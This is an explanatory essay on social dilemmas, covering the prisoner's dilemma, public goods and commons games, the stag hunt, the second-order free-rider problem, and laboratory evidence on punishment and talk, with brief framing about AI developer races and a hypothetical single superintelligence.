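# Coordination failure and credible commitment: groups of people, AI developers and a single superintelligence

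## How can sensible individual choices produce an outcome that everyone dislikes?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. Fishing fleets that empty a sea are in one, and so are lakeside neighbours who all want clean water but each find it cheaper to dump rubbish in the lake. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study such situations with game theory, the mathematical analysis of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They want to know how groups escape these dilemmas, usually through rules, punishment or binding promises, and why groups so often fail to. Writers on artificial intelligence have since asked the same about the companies competing to build it. They also ask whether a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people in almost all cognitive work, would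 avoid these failures if it acted as a single agent.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are one player's payoffs, and higher is better.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting gains the player 1 whatever the other does, so the player can choose it without judging the other's character. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Both players can work this out, so both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

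*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, uses these same four numbers. It notes that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each act of cooperation therefore increases the pair's total payoff by 1, even though it leaves the player who cooperates worse off.

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. A prosecutor offers to free either suspect if he confesses and the other stays silent, in which case the silent one gets a long sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both get a token one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had devised at the RAND Corporation. In early 1950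 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not always defect (the equivalent of confessing). John Nash, who read a draft of the report, objected that the experiment did not show how to play the game once.

A situation is a prisoner's dilemma if each player ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, cooperating alone. The sizes of the payoffs don't matter. The players don't have to be selfish, as long as their goals differ. For example, two charities that care only about their own causes can be in a prisoner's dilemma over fundraising, with each spending money on advertising that mostly cancels out the other's.

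Game theorists predict where play will settle by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches alone rises from 2 to 3. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. *Game Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, uses this point to explain how a race between AI developers could continue even if all of them agreed that it risked catastrophe. Whether the real race has these payoffs is an empirical question.

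### Ten people and a shared pot

Larger groups can be modelled with a public goods game, which economists often run in laboratories with real money. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed.

Ten people each hold 10 units, and an experimenter triples whatever they put into a shared pot and divides it equally among them. If all ten contribute everything, the pot of 100 becomes 300 and each person ends with 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If nine contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 90 becomes 270 and everyone receives 27. The free rider also keeps the original 10 and ends with 37.

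| Others who contribute | Result of contributing | Result of keeping the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 19 |
| 6 | 21 | 28 |
| 9 | 30 | 37 |

The gap is 7 in every row. A player who puts in 10 adds 30 to the pot's final value but gets back only a tenth of that, which is 3. The other 27 goes to the other nine people. The only equilibrium is therefore for nobody to contribute, which leaves the group with 100 units in total when it could have had 300.

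The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players. If the experimenter multiplied the pot by 12, each unit would return 1.2 to the person who gave it, so self-interested players would contribute everything. If the multiplier stayed at 3 and the group grew to a hundred, each unit would return only 0.03, so the temptation to free ride would be stronger. This effect of group size depends on the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Brennan and Brooks, who argue that in realistic cases each further contribution adds less value than the one before. On their analysis, the temptation to free ride grows with the number of people already contributing and does not depend on group size.

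A single defector does less harm in the ten-person game than in the two-person one. If one person free rides, the other nine each end with 27 units instead of 30, still far above the 10 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Even four contributors among six free riders come out slightly ahead, with 12 each, though three would end with only 9. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator gets 0, which is worse than if both had defected. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of defector a foul dealer, and his main example is disarmament, where one holdout can subjugate everyone who disarmed. People may reasonably take more precautions against being at the mercy of a rival than against ending a few units short of the best outcome.

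### Hardin's pasture

The best-known social dilemma comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), which describes a hypothetical pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain that Hardin sets at nearly +1. Everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing, so the herdsman bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another, and every other herdsman does the same until the pasture is ruined.

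Hardin's two figures roughly cancel for the village as a whole, so ruin follows only if we also assume that, past some point, an extra animal destroys more than it is worth. Suppose an extra animal brings its owner 1 unit and does 2 units of damage, shared equally among ten herdsmen. An owner who adds one gains 1 and loses 0.2, but if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 2.

Hardin took the scenario from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist of the 1830s, but left out Lloyd's comparison between common and enclosed land. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* recounts that Lloyd asked why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" and the ground so much barer than in the enclosed fields next to it. In an enclosed field, the owner of the extra animal also owns all the grass it eats.

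Unlike a public good, a commons in this sense can be used up. Grass that one cow eats is gone for the others, whereas national defence protects an extra resident without protecting the rest any less. It is hard to exclude people from either, but a commons fails because people take too much, and a public good fails because they contribute too little. In the pot game, free riding gains 7 however many others contribute. On a pasture, the gain from overgrazing grows as more people hold back, because their restraint leaves more grass. The pot game goes best when everyone contributes everything, but a pasture that nobody grazes is wasted. Whoever enforces a rule on a commons therefore has to find the right amount of use, which is harder than banning use altogether.

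Pollution falls somewhere between the two. Hardin treated it as a commons in reverse, where people put something in instead of taking something out. A factory's share of the harm from its waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it. He thought that private property could protect a pasture but not air or water, which nobody can fence. For those he wanted laws and taxes, or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He rejected appeals to conscience outright. He argued that a person who hears one understands that others will condemn him openly if he ignores it and privately think him a simpleton if he obeys. Hardin also claimed that such appeals breed conscience out of a population, because people who restrain themselves leave fewer descendants. This assumes that children take after their parents in restraint, through genes or upbringing, and he gave no measurements of it. He needed the claim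 for his real subject, which was human population growth and the coercive limits on childbearing that he wanted, and the herdsmen take up only a short passage.

Hardin's passage describes herdsmen who have no rules and apparently never talk to each other, so it proves less than its fame suggests. The encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons* notes that the political economist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that manage shared resources without ruining them. According to EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd*, Hardin later remarked that he should have written of the "unmanaged" commons. Similarly, in W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, free riding on national defence ends only when a state imposes taxes, but the game by itself does not show that a state with the power to tax is the only way to change the payoffs.

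### When trust is enough

Some failures to cooperate have a different cause. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) compares the prisoner's dilemma with a second game that differs in one payoff. With the payoffs used here, the reward for defecting alone falls from 3 to 1. Two cooperators still get 2 each, a lone cooperator still gets 0, and a defector now gets 1 whatever the other player does.

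This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects. The name comes from a remark by Rousseau about hunters. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can leave his post and catch a hare alone, which is worth less but certain. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both chase hares, because in each case neither hunter gains by switching alone.

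Skyrms illustrates the difference between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma with two men in a rowing boat. In the stag hunt, they sit side by side with one oar each. A man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row if the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each man has his own pair of oars, both are very tired, and they can either cross the lake or camp where they are. Both would like to be across, but each prefers not to row no matter what the other does.

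The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt therefore need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows for certain that the other will cooperate still does best by defecting and taking 3. Assurance doesn't help there; only changing the payoffs does. A fine of more than 1 on every defection would make cooperating the better choice in both columns of the table. (In the ten-person game, the fine would have to exceed 7.) In the stag hunt, the payoffs already favour cooperation between people who trust each other, but each player needs a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

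How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on the payoffs. If a shared stag is worth 2, a hare 1 and waiting alone 0, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the other hunter is more likely than not to cooperate. In an earlier address, *The Stag Hunt* (2001), Skyrms makes the stag worth 4 and the hare 3, so a hunter would have to be more than 75 per cent sure of the other. Larger groups require more trust. Skyrms cites David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow they shared but that a thousand never would. If the payoffs are 2, 1 and 0 and everybody must take part, a member of a group of ten has to think each of the others about 93 per cent likely to cooperate, assuming that they decide independently. In a group of a thousand, the figure is about 99.9 per cent.

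Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, with a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. Each player either always defects or retaliates, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. With the payoffs used here, two retaliators can expect a total of 5 each. A constant defector who meets a retaliator expects 4.5, because the expected losses in later rounds exceed the gain from the first. Two constant defectors expect 2.5 each, and a retaliator who meets one expects 1.5. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust rather than solving it, since a player who expects constant defection should still defect.

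### Norms, commitments and single agents

Norms can have a similar effect. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and think should be followed. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri adds that people prefer to follow a norm provided that they have certain expectations about what others do and what others think they ought to do. Suppose that shame lowers a player's payoff by 2 if they break a rule the other player keeps, but not if both break it. The payoff from defecting alone then falls from 3 to 1, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt above. Cooperation can now hold, but so can mutual defection, even among people who agree with the norm, if enough of them come to believe that nobody else follows it.

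A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe will be carried out. An ordinary promise to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma is not credible, because the promiser gains 1 by breaking it. For others to believe the promise, it needs backing, such as a deposit that the promiser would forfeit by breaking it. A promise to cooperate is easier to believe in a stag hunt, because a player who expects the other to trust the promise has no reason to break it.

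A unitary agent is one whose parts act on one set of goals, so that no part gains at the expense of the whole. If one such agent held all ten purses in the public goods game, moving 10 units from any purse into the pot would return 3 to that purse and 27 to the other nine, a net gain of 20. Like the farmer whose field is enclosed, the agent receives the full return on what it puts in, so it would fill the pot and end with 300 without needing a fine or any assurance.

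An agent with one body or one name can still have parts with conflicting preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Gregory Kavka's example of a hungry person made up of two subagents, one concerned with health and the other with taste. Health ranks a granola bar first, then sherbet, then nothing, then ice cream. Taste ranks ice cream first, then sherbet, then nothing, then the granola bar. Each can insist or give way. If only one insists, it gets its first choice. If both give way, the person buys sherbet, and if both insist, the person buys nothing, which both like less. Insisting is better for each whatever the other does, so the person goes hungry. Kavka offered this as a plausible picture of some inner conflicts, but such a conflict is possible even if people's minds don't work this way. This structure may fit companies and governments, whose departments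 often quarrel in public, better than it fits individuals.

The calculation with the ten purses therefore rests on two assumptions. The first is that the agent really is unitary, which an AI system made of many interacting copies might not be. The second is that everyone affected by the agent's choices is part of it, but the people living alongside such a system would not be.

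## Why do people who understand a norm and agree with it still not enforce it?

A fine of more than 7 units would end free riding in the ten-person game, but somebody has to impose it, which takes effort and may provoke revenge. Suppose that nine people contribute their 10 units every round and one man keeps his. Any one of the nine can pay 4 units to punish him, which makes him contribute in one further round. His contribution is worth 3 units to each player, so the nine gain 27 units in total from a punishment that costs one of them 4.

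A contributor who punishes alone ends up worse off, even if all nine know the rule, agree with it and resent the free rider. If nobody punishes, each contributor gets 27 in both rounds, or 54 in total. If one person punishes, that person gets 27 and then 30, minus the 4 for punishing, which makes 53. The other eight get 57 each.

Enforcing a norm burdens the enforcer but benefits everyone, so each person leaves it to others. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. A second-order free rider contributes to the shared pot but doesn't punish people who don't. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes what happens in many models. Contributors who never punish do better than those who do, and gradually replace them. Once punishers are scarce, ordinary free riding becomes advantageous again.

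A single agent that controlled all nine people's resources would spend the 4. Nine separate people could split it at about 0.44 each, but each would prefer that the other eight cover it.

Enforcing the rule still takes a smaller sacrifice than obeying it. A contributor gives up 7 in every round, whereas the punisher in this example ends up only 1 worse off. People who contribute on principle might well give up 1 more, so a little public spirit could do more to sustain enforcement than it does to sustain contributions in the original dilemma. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn, who analysed the second-order problem in 1989, saw that some people might even enforce a rule they break themselves, which he called hypocritical cooperation.

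### Waiting for a volunteer

If the punishment has a longer effect, one person can gain by punishing alone. Suppose the free rider contributes for two further rounds. Each contributor then gains 6, so a person who pays 4 to punish comes out 2 ahead. But that person would do better if someone else punished, because a bystander keeps the full 6.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. One volunteer is enough, and everyone wants someone to volunteer, but each would rather it be somebody else. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* applies the idea to a thief who has stolen from a group. Any one member can recover everybody's money by punishing the thief, but the whole group may lose it if each member waits for another to act.

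The game has nine equilibria in which one particular person punishes and the other eight don't. If the nine are alike and can't talk, they have no way to settle who that person should be. The remaining possibility is that each punishes with some probability, set so that punishing and waiting have the same expected payoff. With two further rounds at stake, punishing yields 2 for certain, while waiting yields 6 if at least one of the other eight punishes and 0 otherwise. The two are equal when the chance that someone else punishes is one in three. Each person then punishes with a probability of only about 5 per cent, and there is a 63 per cent chance that nobody does.

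| Further rounds in which he contributes | Gain to a bystander | Gain to a lone punisher | Chance that each person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 5% | 63% |
| 5 | 15 | 11 | 15% | 23% |
| 10 | 30 | 26 | 22% | 10% |

When the group has many rounds ahead, it is less likely that everyone stays silent, but it can still happen. In the ten-round case, one person in four or five is ready to act, so sometimes several people take on the burden of punishing when one would have been enough. The easiest remedy is for the nine people to differ in some visible way. If the group appoints a monitor, or if one member obviously has the most to gain or the least to fear, everyone can see who should act.

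### Olson on the size of groups

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known account of why large groups fail to act. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that a member of a small group may get such a large share of the benefit that acting is worthwhile even if no one else contributes. As the group grows, each share shrinks, until no member has enough reason to act.

The pot game shows the effect. In a group of five, a reformed free rider's contribution is worth 6 to each member per round, so a punisher who spends 4 recovers it in one round. In a group of ten, it takes two rounds. In a group of a hundred, each member gets only 0.3 per round, so it takes fourteen. Olson also saw that a member with an unusually large stake may act when others won't, and that the smaller members then exploit the larger one.

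His argument depends on members dividing the benefit, but a quiet street is as quiet for fifty households as for five. If punishing a noisy neighbour costs 4 and is worth 6 to every household, it is worthwhile for a single household to do it, however many others live on the street. Group size then matters only through the volunteer's dilemma. The chance that nobody acts rises from 44 per cent with two households to 63 per cent with nine, and never exceeds 67 per cent.

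For large groups, Olson's remedy was selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to contributors or penalties that fall only on free riders. A trade union uses one when it offers its members cheap insurance, but someone has to pay for that insurance. Pamela Oliver in 1980, Toshio Yamagishi in 1986 and Heckathorn in 1989 treated the supply of rewards and penalties as a collective problem in its own right. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) explains that selective incentives take resources to provide, so they are another public good, and people will be tempted to free ride on those too.

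Oliver also compared rewards with penalties. A group has to reward everyone who complies, so rewards take more resources as more people comply. Penalties take resources only when somebody breaks the rule, so a threat that everyone believes takes almost nothing to maintain.

### Punishing people who fail to punish

Punishing the eight bystanders as well would work only if someone were willing to punish them. A bystander who stood to lose more than 4 by staying silent would do better to speak up. But punishing bystanders also burdens the punisher and benefits everyone, so people will leave that to others too. The group would then need to punish those who fail to punish bystanders, then those who fail to punish them, and so on.

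*Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) reviews three ways social scientists had avoided this regress. Many assumed that a state punishes defectors, which doesn't explain how people cooperated before there were states, or how small societies still cooperate with little help from one. Others assumed that punishers lose nothing by punishing, but even a small loss brings the problem back. A few let the chain of punishments continue forever. In Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 model, for example, players punish defectors, people who don't punish defectors, people who don't punish those people, and so on. Henrich and Boyd accept the logic but doubt that anyone behaves like this.

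Punishment can also sustain harmful norms as well as useful ones, as Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* argues. If everyone who breaks a rule or tolerates a breach is punished, obeying is each person's best choice whatever the rule requires. A useless or cruel custom can therefore last even if everybody would be glad to see it go.

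Henrich and Boyd's solution needs only a limited number of stages of punishment. They assume that people mostly copy whoever is doing well but also have some tendency to copy the majority. In a group where nearly everyone contributes and punishes, punishers lose very little, because they have to act only when someone defects by mistake. They have to punish bystanders even less often, because that requires one person to defect by mistake and another to overlook it by mistake. At some stage, enforcers lose so little that even a weak tendency to copy the majority is enough to keep them enforcing. Enforcement at that stage then makes people better off enforcing at the stage before, and so on back to the original contribution.

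In Henrich and Boyd's model, the strength of conformity runs from 0, where people copy only success, to 1, where they copy only the majority. Without punishment, conformity would have to exceed 0.5 to keep people contributing. Henrich and Boyd think this is far too high, because no new practice could spread in such a society. To keep people punishing, conformity has to exceed roughly the error rate multiplied by the ratio of the punisher's loss to the target's loss. If people make mistakes one time in twenty and a punisher loses half as much as the target, conformity has to exceed about 0.025.

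This explains how a very slight tendency to conform could sustain enforcement. But the calculation starts with a group in which nearly everybody already punishes. In a group where hardly anyone does, the same tendency works against the few who try. Henrich and Boyd suggest that the habit then spreads from group to group because cooperative groups do better than their rivals.

### Axelrod's metanorms

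In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested a version of the same idea by computer simulation. He used the term "metanorm" for a norm that people should punish those who don't punish violators. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) describes his model and reports what happened when the two researchers rebuilt it.

In Axelrod's simulation, each of twenty players gets chances to defect. A defector gains 3 points and every other player loses 1. A player's boldness is how much risk of being seen it will accept when defecting, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. The punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After four rounds, the most successful players leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with occasional random changes. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed Axelrod's conclusion that, under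 these rules alone, vengefulness dies out and the norm nearly always collapses.

Axelrod then let players punish anyone they saw ignoring a defection. The punisher again lost 2 points and the target lost 9. He ran the simulation five times for 100 generations, and the norm held every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always held for the first 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

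The norm collapsed because players rarely broke it. When boldness is very low, players defect only when they are unlikely to be seen, so anyone who notices a defection is probably the only witness and can safely ignore it. Players who forgive avoid the payoff loss from punishing, so vengefulness declines, and by the time boldness returns, too few players punish to stop it. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because players broke it often enough that others still noticed who failed to punish.

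A million generations may be longer than any human norm needs to last, although the model doesn't specify how long a generation is. A more damaging result came from changing the size of the penalties. In one round of Axelrod's game, a player can gain at most 3 by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo thought milder penalties more realistic, since people grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting but rarely at those who didn't complain. They divided by ten both what a player loses by punishing a bystander and what the bystander loses, and the norm soon collapsed.

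Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod but cast doubt on his suggestion that metanorms work only if the same people who punish defectors also punish bystanders. Galan and Izquierdo believed that link was essential. Metanorms can sustain a norm for a time in a simulation, but how long depends on details that Axelrod had no strong reason to choose.

### Refusing to help

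Punishment wouldn't create a second-order free rider problem if it left the punisher better off. Panchanathan and Boyd model one such punishment, refusing someone a favour, in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004).

Members of a group first decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Then, in each of many rounds, one member picked at random needs help. The receiver gains more from the help than the giver loses. Members called Shunners contribute to the project and help anyone in good standing, but never anyone in bad standing. A member who didn't contribute is in bad standing for life. A member who fails to help someone in good standing loses their good standing until they next help.

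A Shunner who refuses to help a free rider keeps a good reputation, because the group regards the refusal as justified. The Shunner also avoids the effort of the favour, and so does better than a member who helps everyone. Accidental failures to help increase this advantage, because they give Shunners more people they may refuse. In models where punishing leaves the punisher worse off, such accidents have the opposite effect, because punishers lose a little more with each one they punish.

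The scheme is stable as long as a lifetime of help is worth more than what a member gives up by contributing. In one example, a group of a hundred goes through an average of twenty rounds of mutual aid. With the assumed figures, good standing is worth about 18 units, and a member gives up only 5 by contributing.

This condition doesn't include the project's benefit to the group, so, as Panchanathan and Boyd point out, a project that does more harm than good can last just as well. The group also loses the benefit of every favour its members refuse to do. And the model requires everyone to know what everyone else has done. Panchanathan and Boyd left out cases in which people hold different beliefs about who cooperated, because the mathematics became intractable. This is a large omission because real gossip is often wrong.

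### Acting only if others join

In most models of punishment, each punisher acts alone and automatically. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) argues that people in small societies instead gossip first, find out who else is angry, and confront an offender when enough of them agree.

In the model, people who are willing to punish first signal this by making a sacrifice. If the number of signals reaches a threshold, they contribute and then punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise, they neither contribute nor punish, and lose only what they sacrificed to signal. The sacrifice has to be large enough to deter people who would promise support to trigger punishment and then leave the punishing to others.

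Boyd, Gintis and Bowles also assume that each punisher loses less when others join in, because a heavily outnumbered offender can't do much harm. In their main example, each punisher's loss is inversely proportional to the square of the number of punishers. If the same rule applied in the ten-person game, a lone punisher would lose 4, two would lose 1 each, and four would lose 0.25 each. Two people could then come out ahead by correcting the free rider for even a single round, because each would gain 3 and lose 1.

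A third contributor could still gain 3 without helping to punish. The threshold limits this temptation. If the two will act only together and nobody else is willing, neither can drop out without ending the punishment and losing the 2 they would have gained. When more people are willing than the threshold requires, any one of them can stop and the punishment will continue. The population therefore settles at a mixture of punishers and others, including people who contribute but never punish.

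Punishers can have trouble spreading when they are rare. In the model, a population with no punishers was stable when group members were unrelated, because a rare punisher mostly spent effort on signals that nobody answered. Punishers could spread from small beginnings if members were slightly related (0.07, roughly the average within human foraging groups, compared with 0.5 for full siblings) and the benefit of cooperating was four times what the cooperator gave up, but only if each punisher needed no more than three others to join in. Four punishers in a group of eighteen were enough to secure about two thirds of the gains possible with higher thresholds. If punishing didn't get easier as more people joined in, punishers had to be much more common before their strategy became stable.

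Other models rely on other helpful conditions. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, discuss one by Christoph Hauert and colleagues in which people may leave the group and live on their own. Those who leave undermine a population of defectors, which lets cooperators move in and allows punishers to increase from small numbers. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing returns to scale*, get a similar result if each extra contribution is worth more than the last. They say every earlier solution needed stringent assumptions. *The evolution of punishing institutions* (2020) is less critical of the earlier work, concluding that models can solve both free-rider problems together when some other mechanism already favours cooperation. None of these models shows that agreeing with a norm is enough to make people enforce it.

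### Three reasons for the same silence

An outsider who sees nine people ignore a free rider can't tell why. They may have no incentive to act, they may be willing to act but doubt that the others would join them, or they may disagree about whether the free rider has done anything wrong.

Better understanding does little to make people enforce a norm when they have no incentive to. In the one-round example, a contributor who does the calculation learns that staying silent is the better choice. Under the existing incentives, understanding helps only if people have miscalculated, for instance by expecting the free rider to reform for one round when he would really reform for five. It may also persuade them to change the incentives together, perhaps by paying one person to punish, an arrangement that Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) tested in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a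 public goods game*.

A different problem is that people may doubt the others will join in. Suppose that the free rider gives way only if all nine confront him at once. Each person who confronts him loses 1 whether or not he gives way, but if all nine take part, each also gains 3, for a net gain of 2. In this game, known as a stag hunt, each person should take part if they think the chance that all the others will is greater than one in three. If the others decide independently, that means thinking each of the eight is more than about 87 per cent likely to take part.

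Even if all nine are willing, their silence can hide it. Each knows they are silent out of caution but assumes the others are silent out of indifference. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance: most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others don't. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

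Information can therefore end this kind of silence, but it may have to be public. If each of the nine receives a private letter saying that everyone is willing, each may still wonder whether the others have read theirs. They need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A show of hands in a meeting comes close to providing this, because each person sees the hands and sees the others seeing them.

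People can support a norm in general terms and still disagree about what it requires. Suppose one of the ten has lost her job and puts in 5 units instead of 10. Some members think the rule is to give everything, and others think it is to give what one can afford. If someone with the stricter view punishes her, those with the other view see an unprovoked attack and may punish the punisher.

Panchanathan and Boyd model a split of this kind by putting a few Shunners into a population whose members help one another but attach no importance to the shared project. The Shunners refuse to help people who haven't contributed to it. The others see no good reason for this, so they refuse to help the Shunners in return. The Shunners lose most of the benefits of mutual aid and die out, unless they interact mostly with other Shunners. With the figures used in the paper, even a relatedness of 0.25, the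 level of half-siblings, was enough to prevent this only if mutual aid lasted fewer than about ten rounds.

Explanation can settle such a dispute when the rule is vague or the facts are in doubt. For example, the stricter members may not know that she lost her job. If they know and still think she should pay in full, more discussion will only make the disagreement clearer. The group then needs a way to decide, such as a vote that both sides accept.

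Publicity can also make punishment less likely when one person is enough to carry it out. If all nine have to act together, learning that the others are willing is a reason to join them. But if one is enough and the free rider would reform for two rounds after being punished, a member does better to wait when they think the chance that somebody else will act is more than one-third. So if all nine declare at a meeting that they are ready to punish but don't decide who will, they may all wait for someone else to do it.

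## What happens when people are given the power to punish or to manage a shared resource?

If people cared only about their own payoffs, nobody would give up money to punish a free rider they will never meet again. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested this on 112 students. Each student received 20 tokens a round and played in a group of four. Each token put into the group's project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them.

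Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, the students saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then assign points to one another. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The punisher lost 1 token for assigning one point and 30 for assigning ten. In one version, a computer reshuffled the groups after every round, and the students never learned whom they were playing with. If a free rider contributed more after being punished, the benefit almost always went to people other than the punisher.

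The students punished anyway. In the reshuffled groups, they contributed 11.5 tokens on average when they could punish and 3.7 when they couldn't. In groups that stayed together, contributions in the last round averaged 18.2 tokens with punishment and 3.2 without. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had used it, so the students evidently expected free riders to be punished. In the fixed groups, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others did lose about two thirds of that round's earnings on average.

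Fehr and Gächter published a stricter version in 2002, with 240 students who never met the same person twice. Over six rounds, 84 per cent of them punished somebody at least once. In about three quarters of the punishments, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Fehr and Gächter thought anger was the reason, though much of their evidence came from asking students how they would feel about an imaginary free rider.

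So people don't always leave enforcement to others, even when they gain nothing by enforcing. But enforcement was easy in the laboratory, because people punished anonymously, risked only small sums and could see on a computer exactly who had contributed what.

Pure self-interest also fails to explain how people behave without punishment. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which people typically began by contributing 40 to 60 per cent of what they had. By the last round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to people who will contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. If everyone contributes 10 tokens in the first round and then 90 per cent of the others' average contribution in the previous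 round, contributions fall below 4 tokens by the tenth round, even though nobody set out to keep everything.

### Does punishment pay for itself?

Higher contributions don't necessarily make a group richer, because punishment destroys money. In many of these experiments, a punisher spends 1 token to take 3 from the target, so 4 tokens disappear. In a group of three where each token contributed pays 0.5 to every member, an extra token returns 1.5 in total, a net gain of only 0.5. The target then has to contribute 8 extra tokens for the group to recover its loss, and a short game may end before that happens.

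In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton had 207 people play this game for either ten or fifty rounds, as *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports. In the short game, punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens but lowered each player's earnings by 4.7 tokens a round. In the long game, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3. The extra contributions in the long game were worth 4.8 tokens a round to each player, so punishment must have cost each player only about 1.8 tokens a round, compared with about 6.5 in the short game.

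In *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Bryner reports Gächter's explanation that freeloaders behave once they learn there are punishers around, so the punishers rarely have to act. But the threat has to last. Average earnings dropped sharply in the fiftieth round, when players had no future earnings to protect.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis objected that this experiment restricted how people could punish, leaving players no proper opportunity to avenge a punishment. People who deal with one another for years usually have that opportunity. When they allowed revenge in a long game, they found that groups earned no more than in a game without punishment.

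### Talking before punishing

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this claim in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). People in groups of eight repeatedly chose how many tokens to put into a shared resource, which returned less per token as the group put in more. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine one another, and some could do both. The table shows the share of the greatest possible gain that groups with large endowments obtained, after subtracting fees and fines.

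| Talk | Fines | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21% |
| None | Available | 9% |
| Once | None | 55% |
| Repeatedly | None | 73% |
| Once | Available because the experimenter said so | 67% |
| Once | Available because the group chose them | 90% |

When people could fine each other but not talk, they ended up poorer than they were without fines. They used the resource a little more sensibly, but spent more on punishing than they gained, and some of the punishment was blind revenge. Letting people talk without fines worked far better, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines did best, and seldom needed to use them. That last result comes from only a few groups, and those that voted for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

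A much larger study, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026), has since supported the emphasis on talk. It varied fourteen features of the game at once, while most earlier experiments had varied one or two. Its 7,100 participants played 360 versions online, in groups of two to twenty and for up to thirty rounds.

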